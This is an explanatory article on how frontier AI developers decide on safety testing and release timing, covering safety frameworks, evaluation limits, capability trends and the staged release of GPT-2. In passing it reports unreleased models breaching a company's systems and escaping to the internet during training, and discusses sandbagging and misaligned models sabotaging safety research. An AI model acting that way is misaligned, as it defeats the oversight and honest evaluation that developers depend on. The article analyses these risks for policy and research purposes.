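# How AI developers decide whether a capable model needs slower release or less safety work

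## How a developer decides how much safety work a new model needs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general ability yet reached. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Before each release, the developer must decide how much testing and protection the new model needs. If it does too little, the model may help someone break into computer networks or, in the worst case that developers plan for, make a biological weapon. Doing too much takes weeks of work and a good deal of computing power to guard against things the model could never have done, while competitors go on selling their models. The developer must usually decide without knowing what the model can do, because a frontier model's abilities emerge from training on vast amounts of data rather than being programmed in. Testers find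 them afterwards, sometimes long afterwards.

### From training to general release

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, first using text and then using practice tasks in which the model often writes and runs code. The developer's own staff then use the model, often well before any release, in a stage called internal deployment. Next, the developer may give limited access to chosen outside users, such as security teams, before a general release to the public or to any paying customer. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. This is called an open-weights release, and it cannot be undone because nobody can recall the copies.

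A model can cause harm before its general release. A thief could steal the model file during training and would get it without the safeguards that the developer adds later. A model with tools can also do damage from inside the training cluster. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September a research model still in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's own account.

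Internal deployment gives the model access to more systems. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the open internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. IT之家 reported that the harms to watch for are evasion of security limits and leaks of sensitive data. A model that speeds up AI research also has its first effects at this stage, because the developer's own researchers are its first users. With limited access, the danger comes from people outside the company, such as a tester whom the developer wrongly trusted or someone who has taken over a tester's account. There are few testers, however, and the developer knows who they are. After general release, the model has many users the developer doesn't know. Professional hackers can use it to automate their attacks, and a terrorist can ask it why a laboratory step went wrong.

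A developer relies on different protections at different stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxing (running the model in an isolated computing environment) and monitoring during training, because that is when it is least sure of the model's alignment, or whether the model will act as its developer intends. Once people use the model for real work, the company relies more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

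### What the work consists of, and what it costs

A developer starts by testing what the model can do. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes questions written by domain experts that cover five steps of making a threat: the first idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, such as to order precursor materials online. Because these tests are automated, OpenAI can run them on every model. It calls them "scalable evaluations" and decides in advance what score on each one counts as a warning. When it needs better evidence, it can order a "deep dive", which may involve attacks on the model by human experts, a wet-lab study or an assessment by an outside laboratory.

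A test can underestimate a model if testers don't put enough effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI aims to elicit as much as a determined attacker could. It tests at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, call tools and retry), and uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also retrain the model, since attackers will.

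Developers also work to make the model safer. Alignment training teaches it to follow instructions and to avoid harm in unforeseen situations. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, human investigators, and identity checks on customers. Security protects the weights through strict access rules, encryption and staff on call day and night. Outsiders may review any of this, though their independence varies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer payment to their external testers.

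There are few firm figures on the resources that safety work takes, and the same index could not assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. Staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards success on tasks, for two weeks on models meant for deployment while it hardened its research systems. It reported substantial engineering work and significant delays to research. This was one company in an unusual summer, and a developer with a weaker model would face a smaller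 burden, but the burden is large enough to explain why a developer wants a rule for when to take it on.

### The rule that the frameworks share

The larger developers have written rules for deciding how much safety work a model needs. They publish them in documents called responsible scaling policies, preparedness frameworks or frontier safety frameworks, the first of which appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the twelve that existed at the end of 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger protections become necessary. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have the stated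 safeguards in place before continuing, and must stop if it cannot build them. Nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met those conditions, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without ready precedent.

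| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
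| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as a superhuman research agent or by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

In practice, the levels differ in when safeguards are required. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment and must secure the model's weights during development. Security is the only requirement listed at High for self-improvement, while cybersecurity also requires protections against the model itself before large-scale internal deployment. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so the rule for all three areas was to halt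 further development until it had. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, shortly before its *Path to Astra* named the first model at Critical.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed their policies the same way. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". Its lower weapons threshold, as reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is close to OpenAI's High. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The upper threshold instead concerns substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable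 path. It sets these levels for misalignment as well as for misuse and AI research. Its first weapons level is based on how much harm a model could add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a similar baseline, the tools of 2021. Under either definition, a model can cross the threshold even if a rival already sells an equally capable one.

### Who signs off

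At OpenAI, the test results go into a Capabilities Report, which is reviewed by an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for closer investigation. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the measures against each route to severe harm and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, more evaluation, or stronger protections.

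OpenAI's safety advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The check on a chief executive who wants to release a model therefore depends on whether the board would overrule them, which the document cannot settle. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team behind this work in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

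Other companies have told the public less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, found that only Anthropic's framework, of the twelve reviewed, described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

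### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network. One success under fair conditions is enough to show that it can, but a failure only shows that it couldn't with those prompts, tools and number of attempts. A better scaffold next month may change the result.

Testers can measure only the best score a model reaches under the elicitation methods they try, and another method might produce a higher one. A measured score above the threshold therefore proves that the model can exceed it, but a score below the threshold doesn't prove that the model can't. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of tries, 100 independent tries will miss the ability about 37% of the time, and testers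 need roughly 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Some models may also do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds to that by eliciting harder or assuming a cautious upper bound.

Still, people who worry about risk tend to overlook a limit to this asymmetry. Most tests measure only a proxy for the harmful ability. High scores on written virology questions show that a model can answer such questions, but a novice using it might still fail in the lab. A trial comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it would directly measure uplift, or how much the model improves their performance on the harmful task. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models it graded. So a developer can easily end up with a model that scores highly on every proxy test without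 anyone knowing whether it is dangerous.

Ruling out a threshold means showing, with adequate evidence, that a model is below it. When a developer cannot do this, the cautious course is to make a precautionary classification, which treats the model as if it were above the threshold. OpenAI did this for biology in 2025 and again in August 2026. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in the second case the company tightened controls on a model because it could not exclude the Critical level in cybersecurity and had not yet reached a final finding. OpenAI's written procedure is less strict in one respect. If the automated tests stay under their warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. This allows the group to rule out a threshold using the evidence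 that is easiest to gather, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about lower bounds, although the group can ask for more evidence.

A safety case is a more demanding form of the argument, in which the developer sets out structured reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments from inability (the model cannot do the harm), from control (the safeguards would stop it) and from alignment (the model would not try). Until 2025 OpenAI relied mainly on inability, writing that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence". An inability argument works only if the developer can rule out that the model is able to do the harm, and it gets weaker with every gain in ability. Once it fails, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, which requires different experiments, such as counting how many fake accounts an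 attacker can open before anyone notices. OpenAI used to rerun the ability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, but later called that approach flawed. By November 2026 it had made safety cases part of its process and conceded that they slow its releases.

### When to test

One plan is to test the finished model shortly before release. Testers then examine the same model that customers will get, so they don't have to extrapolate. This suits harms that require public access to the model, because a bad result can still stop the launch. But it does nothing about harms that begin in training or internal deployment, and the test comes when a delay would hurt the developer most. OpenAI's framework mainly follows this plan, but also provides for testing an earlier checkpoint when forecasts point to severe risk during development. OpenAI's practice has lagged behind that provision.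 The company told the Future of Life Institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

A developer can instead test at intervals, during training and after release, and keep a safety margin between the measured ability and the threshold. The margin should be wide enough to cover errors in the test and progress before the next one. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include such margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. As a hypothetical example, suppose the relevant ability doubles every six months, the developer tests every six months, and better elicitation could raise any measured score by half. The true ability could then reach three times the last measurement (2 × 1.5) before the next test, so the developer should act when the measured score passes a third of the threshold. If it tests every three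 months, the ability grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between tests, and the developer can wait until the score is nearly half the threshold.

A developer that tests often can use a thinner safety margin, but one whose tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities needs a thicker one. The drawback of a margin is that some models will trigger heavy safety measures at, for example, a third of the dangerous level and never get near it. Nobody knows in advance how fast capabilities will grow, and a sudden jump can overshoot any margin based on past growth. Developers can combine testing plans, and for a threshold like Critical, where the duties begin during development, testing only the final model would be too late. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover when or how often to test, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

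### How outside assessors grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting what competitors have already written. The frameworks are weakest on points that directly affect the if-then rule. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and the frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they should state a measurable condition. They also hedge the decision to pause with phrases like "may consider".

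These percentages are scores for written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful company with a terse one. The version of Anthropic's policy graded in the study is no longer in force. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' conduct as well as their written frameworks, using evidence up to early June 2026. Its panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale AI risks, and several of its panellists are well-known critics of the companies, so a less critical panel might have given higher grades. But SaferAI also criticised the frameworks for thresholds without numbers, weak independent oversight and unclear authority. The institute also found that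 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

The law has begun to enforce developers' safety frameworks, but it creates mixed incentives. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, which gives developers some reason to keep their promises but also a reason to keep them vague. OpenAI has since argued for industry-wide thresholds, with each developer proving that its safeguards are adequate before passing one, so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits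 on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This would provide a number for general ability, but a developer would still have to find out what the model can do with a pathogen or a power grid.

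## The argument from present ability and the argument from trajectory

When tests leave a model's abilities unclear, the developer has to rely on a broader view of the state of AI. The argument from present ability is that current models cannot do enough harm to justify heavy measures. The argument from trajectory is that measures should fit the abilities expected soon, not only those measured now. These are not simply arguments for fast and slow release, since one of the more careful cases for releasing models quickly comes from someone who worries about AI taking over.

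### Present ability

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give a full version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Applied to a release decision, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI does good or harm mainly when people put it to use, and people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are costly.
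2. Test scores overstate what a model can do in practice.
3. A developer can do little inside the model to prevent misuse, because a harmful request often looks just like a harmless one.
4. Defences outside the model work against attackers with or without AI, and defenders need capable models to improve them.
5. Heavy restrictions on models therefore cost a lot and prevent little, and the effort should go into society's defences.

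The history of electricity supports the point about adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric motors did little for productivity because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around production lines. On test scores, the essay's example is GPT-4, which reportedly matched the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam. The exam mostly rewards recall of the law, so the result is a poor guide to whether the model could prepare a good legal filing.

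Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password, illustrates the difficulty with safeguards. A criminal and a marketing department may both ask a model for a persuasive email. The harm comes from combining that email with a list of targets and stolen credentials, which the model is never given. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on mail filters, safer browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of materials and equipment. They also want defenders to have strong models, and cite Google's use of language models in fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program unusual inputs.

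The point about adoption is much weaker for misuse than for economic change, because a criminal can start using a new tool the same day, while a hospital may take years to reorganise around it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and base their case about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they object that open-weights models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restriction cannot gain much time.

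A few months could still help if defenders use them to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to government action that is precautionary, burdens companies rather than the people who cause harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A developer that holds back its own model for a month is precautionary, but it isn't coercing anyone or bypassing a legislature. So their case is much stronger against a licensing regime than against a voluntary delay.

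Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument both on AI as it is and on a forecast that its transformative effects will take decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that the rest will be gradual. Its author nevertheless suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. If AI is abnormally powerful, he or she argues, it is even more important not to slow down defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks.

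### Gradual release

A delay costs the developer revenue and keeps users from benefiting from the model in the meantime. It also affects how well people outside the developer understand AI, which is the main concern of *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. When the public can use each new model, more people see what AI can do, outside researchers can study it, and defenders can work with it. The public also encounters improvements one at a time rather than several at once after a long delay.

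The post's main concern is that a misaligned model could automate AI research inside a company and shape the goals of its successors. By the time the company considers releasing a successor, it may be too late to intervene. Holding a model back from the public while staff keep using it doesn't address this danger, and it widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Based on this argument from trajectory, the post recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment.

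The post's author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and finds the effect over one to five years unclear. The author also thinks the biggest drawback of release may be that competitors use the new model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs. The author judges the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then withholding, to be "quite low". The argument for releasing that model depends on this personal judgement.

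Limited access is a possible compromise, but the post's author guesses that it misses most of the benefits. That guess seems too pessimistic for software flaws, where the maintainers of a few widely used programs can protect millions of people with a patch. It is more plausible for public understanding, since a few dozen security teams cannot show everyone else what is coming.

Gradual release works best for harms that society can survive and learn from. Banks would learn what to look for from a wave of AI-written scams, but an engineered pandemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn about laboratory security. The post notes that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusing dangerous requests also hinders defenders less in biology. A developer persuaded by this argument could release a model promptly and still keep strict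 biological safeguards on it.

### Trajectory

In capture-the-flag challenges, a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 27% on these challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it expected the trend to continue. For cybersecurity, it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'", the lower of its two thresholds.

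The reasoning behind this kind of rule can be set out as follows:

1. Dangerous abilities are rising quickly, and recent growth is a reasonable guide to the next few months.
2. Safeguards take time to build and test.
3. Developers test at intervals, and a test can miss part of what a model can do.
4. Some of the possible harms are too large to correct afterwards.
5. A developer should therefore prepare for the abilities it expects by the time it could next respond.

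The scores are weaker evidence than they look. The November model was built for coding, so some of the rise may reflect specialisation rather than three months of general progress. The scale also stops at 100%, so nobody can extrapolate the trend for long. The exercises are only a proxy for an attack on a company whose staff are watching the network. Without claiming that the November model had reached High, OpenAI used the trend to decide when to start work on safeguards against misuse and on tiered access for network defenders. Starting early causes fairly little delay, because much of the work can be done before a model is ready to sell.

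Google had reasoned similarly that March. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Google said that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it accelerated its work on mitigations. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that companies are approaching their own thresholds. It argues that thresholds should include a safety margin, that independent bodies should help set them, and that companies should be prepared to refuse a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued from trajectory in his essays.

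Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that good evidence may not exist until someone has built a model that clearly poses the risk, and by then the danger may already be significant. But rules written too early may be badly designed and obstruct useful work. He proposes adopting rough safety practices early and revising them often, much as technology companies do with their products. This means accepting some badly justified rules in order to learn sooner which ones work.

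The argument from trajectory does not by itself justify withholding a harmless model, because a model's weights don't improve after the developer publishes it. The prospect of a dangerous successor is a reason to build the successor's safeguards now. To justify delaying the current model, the developer needs a reason to doubt that it is harmless. For example, a test may have missed an ability, or outsiders may soon build tools around the model.

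### Preparing for later models

Some safety researchers at AI companies think that present models pose little catastrophic risk but that little time remains to prepare for ones that do. On this view, a developer can release today's models with modest safeguards and should focus its safety work on what later models will require. It should design tests for the next level of ability before any model reaches it, since a good test takes several attempts. It should also start early on securing model weights and developing methods to check whether a model is really aligned, because both take a long time.

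The need is greatest if developers plan to use AI systems for much of their later safety research. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment science blog warns that those systems, if misaligned, might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform. Researchers would then either lose the use of their best tools or trust them and fail to notice the damage. Ideally, they would know how to tell whether alignment training had worked before reaching that point, but the post says they are unlikely to manage this adequately in time.

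This position is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the dangers of today's models. But a developer must know when the preparation period has ended, and the abilities that would end it are hard to measure. Many who hold this view also want their company to stay near the frontier to study the most capable systems, but staying there adds to the competition that shortens the time left to prepare. And if the company leaves the hardest alignment problems to future models, it must trust those models before it has solved the problems.

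### What another week is worth

Both arguments can be put into a simple sum. Suppose a model is ready, and the developer is considering another week of testing and safety work. Let *p* be the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if released now, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of the expected harm that the week's work would remove, and *c* the cost of waiting a week, including what users and defenders lose. Waiting is worthwhile if

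*p* × *H* × *r* > *c*

The figures below are invented, with *c* at $500 million in both cases.

| | *p* | *H* | *r* | Expected harm avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 0.1% | $10 billion | 10% | $1 million | Release |
| High estimate | 1% | $1 trillion | 10% | $1 billion | Wait |

In the low case, the developer would spend $500 million to avoid $1 million in expected harm. Even if *p* were a hundred times higher, at 10%, it should still release. In the high case, waiting is worth the cost as long as *p* is above 0.5%, so two people who agreed about everything else could reach opposite decisions because their estimates of *p* differed by half a percentage point.

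The developer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose that each week of delay removes 10% of the remaining risk. In the high case, the seventh week avoids about $531 million in expected harm, but the eighth avoids only $478 million, which is less than another week of delay would cost, so the developer should release after seven weeks. A little under half of the original risk remains at that point, and because further waiting would never reduce it to zero, a developer that required zero risk would never release the model.

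The value of the week's delay depends on whose losses are counted. If a catastrophe would cost the developer only 5% of the $1 trillion, the delay is worth $50 million to the company and $1 billion to everyone. A purely self-interested company would release, even if it agreed with its critics about every probability. Other people also share the benefits of release, so a company that ignored what defenders lose from a delay could wait too long.

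Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole method for setting AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Such differences matter, as in the example, where the expected harm in the two rows differs by a factor of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help under many different assumptions, such as better defences.

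This is a good reason not to trust a precise answer. But a developer with a finished model must release it or wait, and either choice implies some view about whether an extra week is worthwhile. The calculation at least shows where people disagree and when more evidence would help, because testing can change *p* as well as reduce harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the matter. Spending a week on a test that could settle whether a model is dangerous would be far more valuable than spending it on small improvements to the model's safeguards.

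### How far ability can move between tests

In a second invented example, a developer measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its newest model scores 20 hours, the capability threshold is 40 hours, and the next test is six months away. If ability doubles every *d* months, the developer's newest model at that test will score 20 × 2^(6/*d*) hours.

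| | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| The 20-hour result is accurate | 36 hours | 57 hours |
| The true figure is 1.5 times higher, 30 hours | 54 hours | 85 hours |

If the test was accurate, the decision depends on the growth rate. At the slower rate, the model's ability stays just under the threshold until the next test, and at the faster rate it crosses after four months. But if the test understated ability by a factor of 1.5, ability crosses the threshold at either rate, after about three months at the slower one and less than two at the faster. The developer would therefore do better to improve its test than to argue about the trend.

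Even the slower, accurate case leaves a margin of only four hours. A developer that tests twice a year and needs three months to build new safeguards should start building them immediately, whichever growth rate it believes. This is the strongest practical argument for planning from trajectory, but it doesn't show that today's 20-hour model needs the protections meant for a 40-hour model.

### How well anyone can measure the trend

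The doubling times in the example come from real estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its chance of success. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

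chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. The number describes how hard the tasks are for people, and says nothing about how long the agent can run on its own.

A model can also be very reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker with a choice of methods could pick one that the model always gets right.

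METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3 times a year. By early 2026, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, they were growing tenfold a year, which means doubling in a little under four months. The same post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base and couldn't keep up that rate once that spending took a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

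The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the invented example, the true value could then be 46 hours, already over the threshold, or about 9 hours, which would stay under it for six months even at the faster growth rate. The trend would also be biased if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not rule out.

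A doubling of a model's time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare human completion time with difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, but there is less reason to discount growth in models whose time horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes.

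The best models have also exceeded the range that the tests can measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The 20-hour score in the example would fall in that range. METR's newer results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

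Results from inside the companies show an even larger gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections implied.

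Part of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's figures are for a skilled person new to the project, and an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam makes a good case against treating a benchmark horizon as a forecast of how soon AI will automate research. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails and a model can learn from the result. Making a biological weapon involves far more messy physical work, so the argument from present ability has more force there. A laboratory trial of novices using mid-2025 models has also tested it more directly.

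### False alarms and missed progress

People who distrust the argument from trajectory can point to failed predictions. Critics call OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 a false alarm. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a scenario in which models do software tasks that take people months by late 2026. Naam estimates that this task length is more than 100 times too high for real work inside AI companies. Forecasts of danger also tend to get attention before anyone can check them.

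Forecasters have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the best model was at about five hours, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* the forecaster raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so the curve was not the only evidence for the upward revision.

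Nobody has properly measured whether the forecast of 100 hours was right, and it may prove too high. The January median does look too low. An estimate that Naam reproduces, extrapolated from Anthropic's own index of ability, puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours in November. There was a similar surprise over how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, whereas the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

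These forecasts are few and were chosen partly because they went wrong, so they cannot establish which error is more common. They do show that a developer should plan for a range of growth rates. A false alarm is also weaker evidence against caution than it seems. In the invented high-cost case, waiting a week breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. If a developer applied the rule perfectly at that level of risk, 199 of every 200 alarms would have come to nothing even without the delay. The 200 weeks of delay would still cost $100 billion, and the developer's staff, customers and regulators would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the last one.

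## OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. This was the first well-known case of a developer withholding a language model for that reason. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that GPT-2 still set records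 on seven of the eight tasks OpenAI tried, though nobody had tuned it for them.

### Release in four stages

On 14 February, OpenAI published the smallest of GPT-2's four sizes and held back the other three, along with the training code and the dataset. It also let a few news outlets try a demo, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

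| Parameters | Release date | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 (Cornell survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | 8% | not reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

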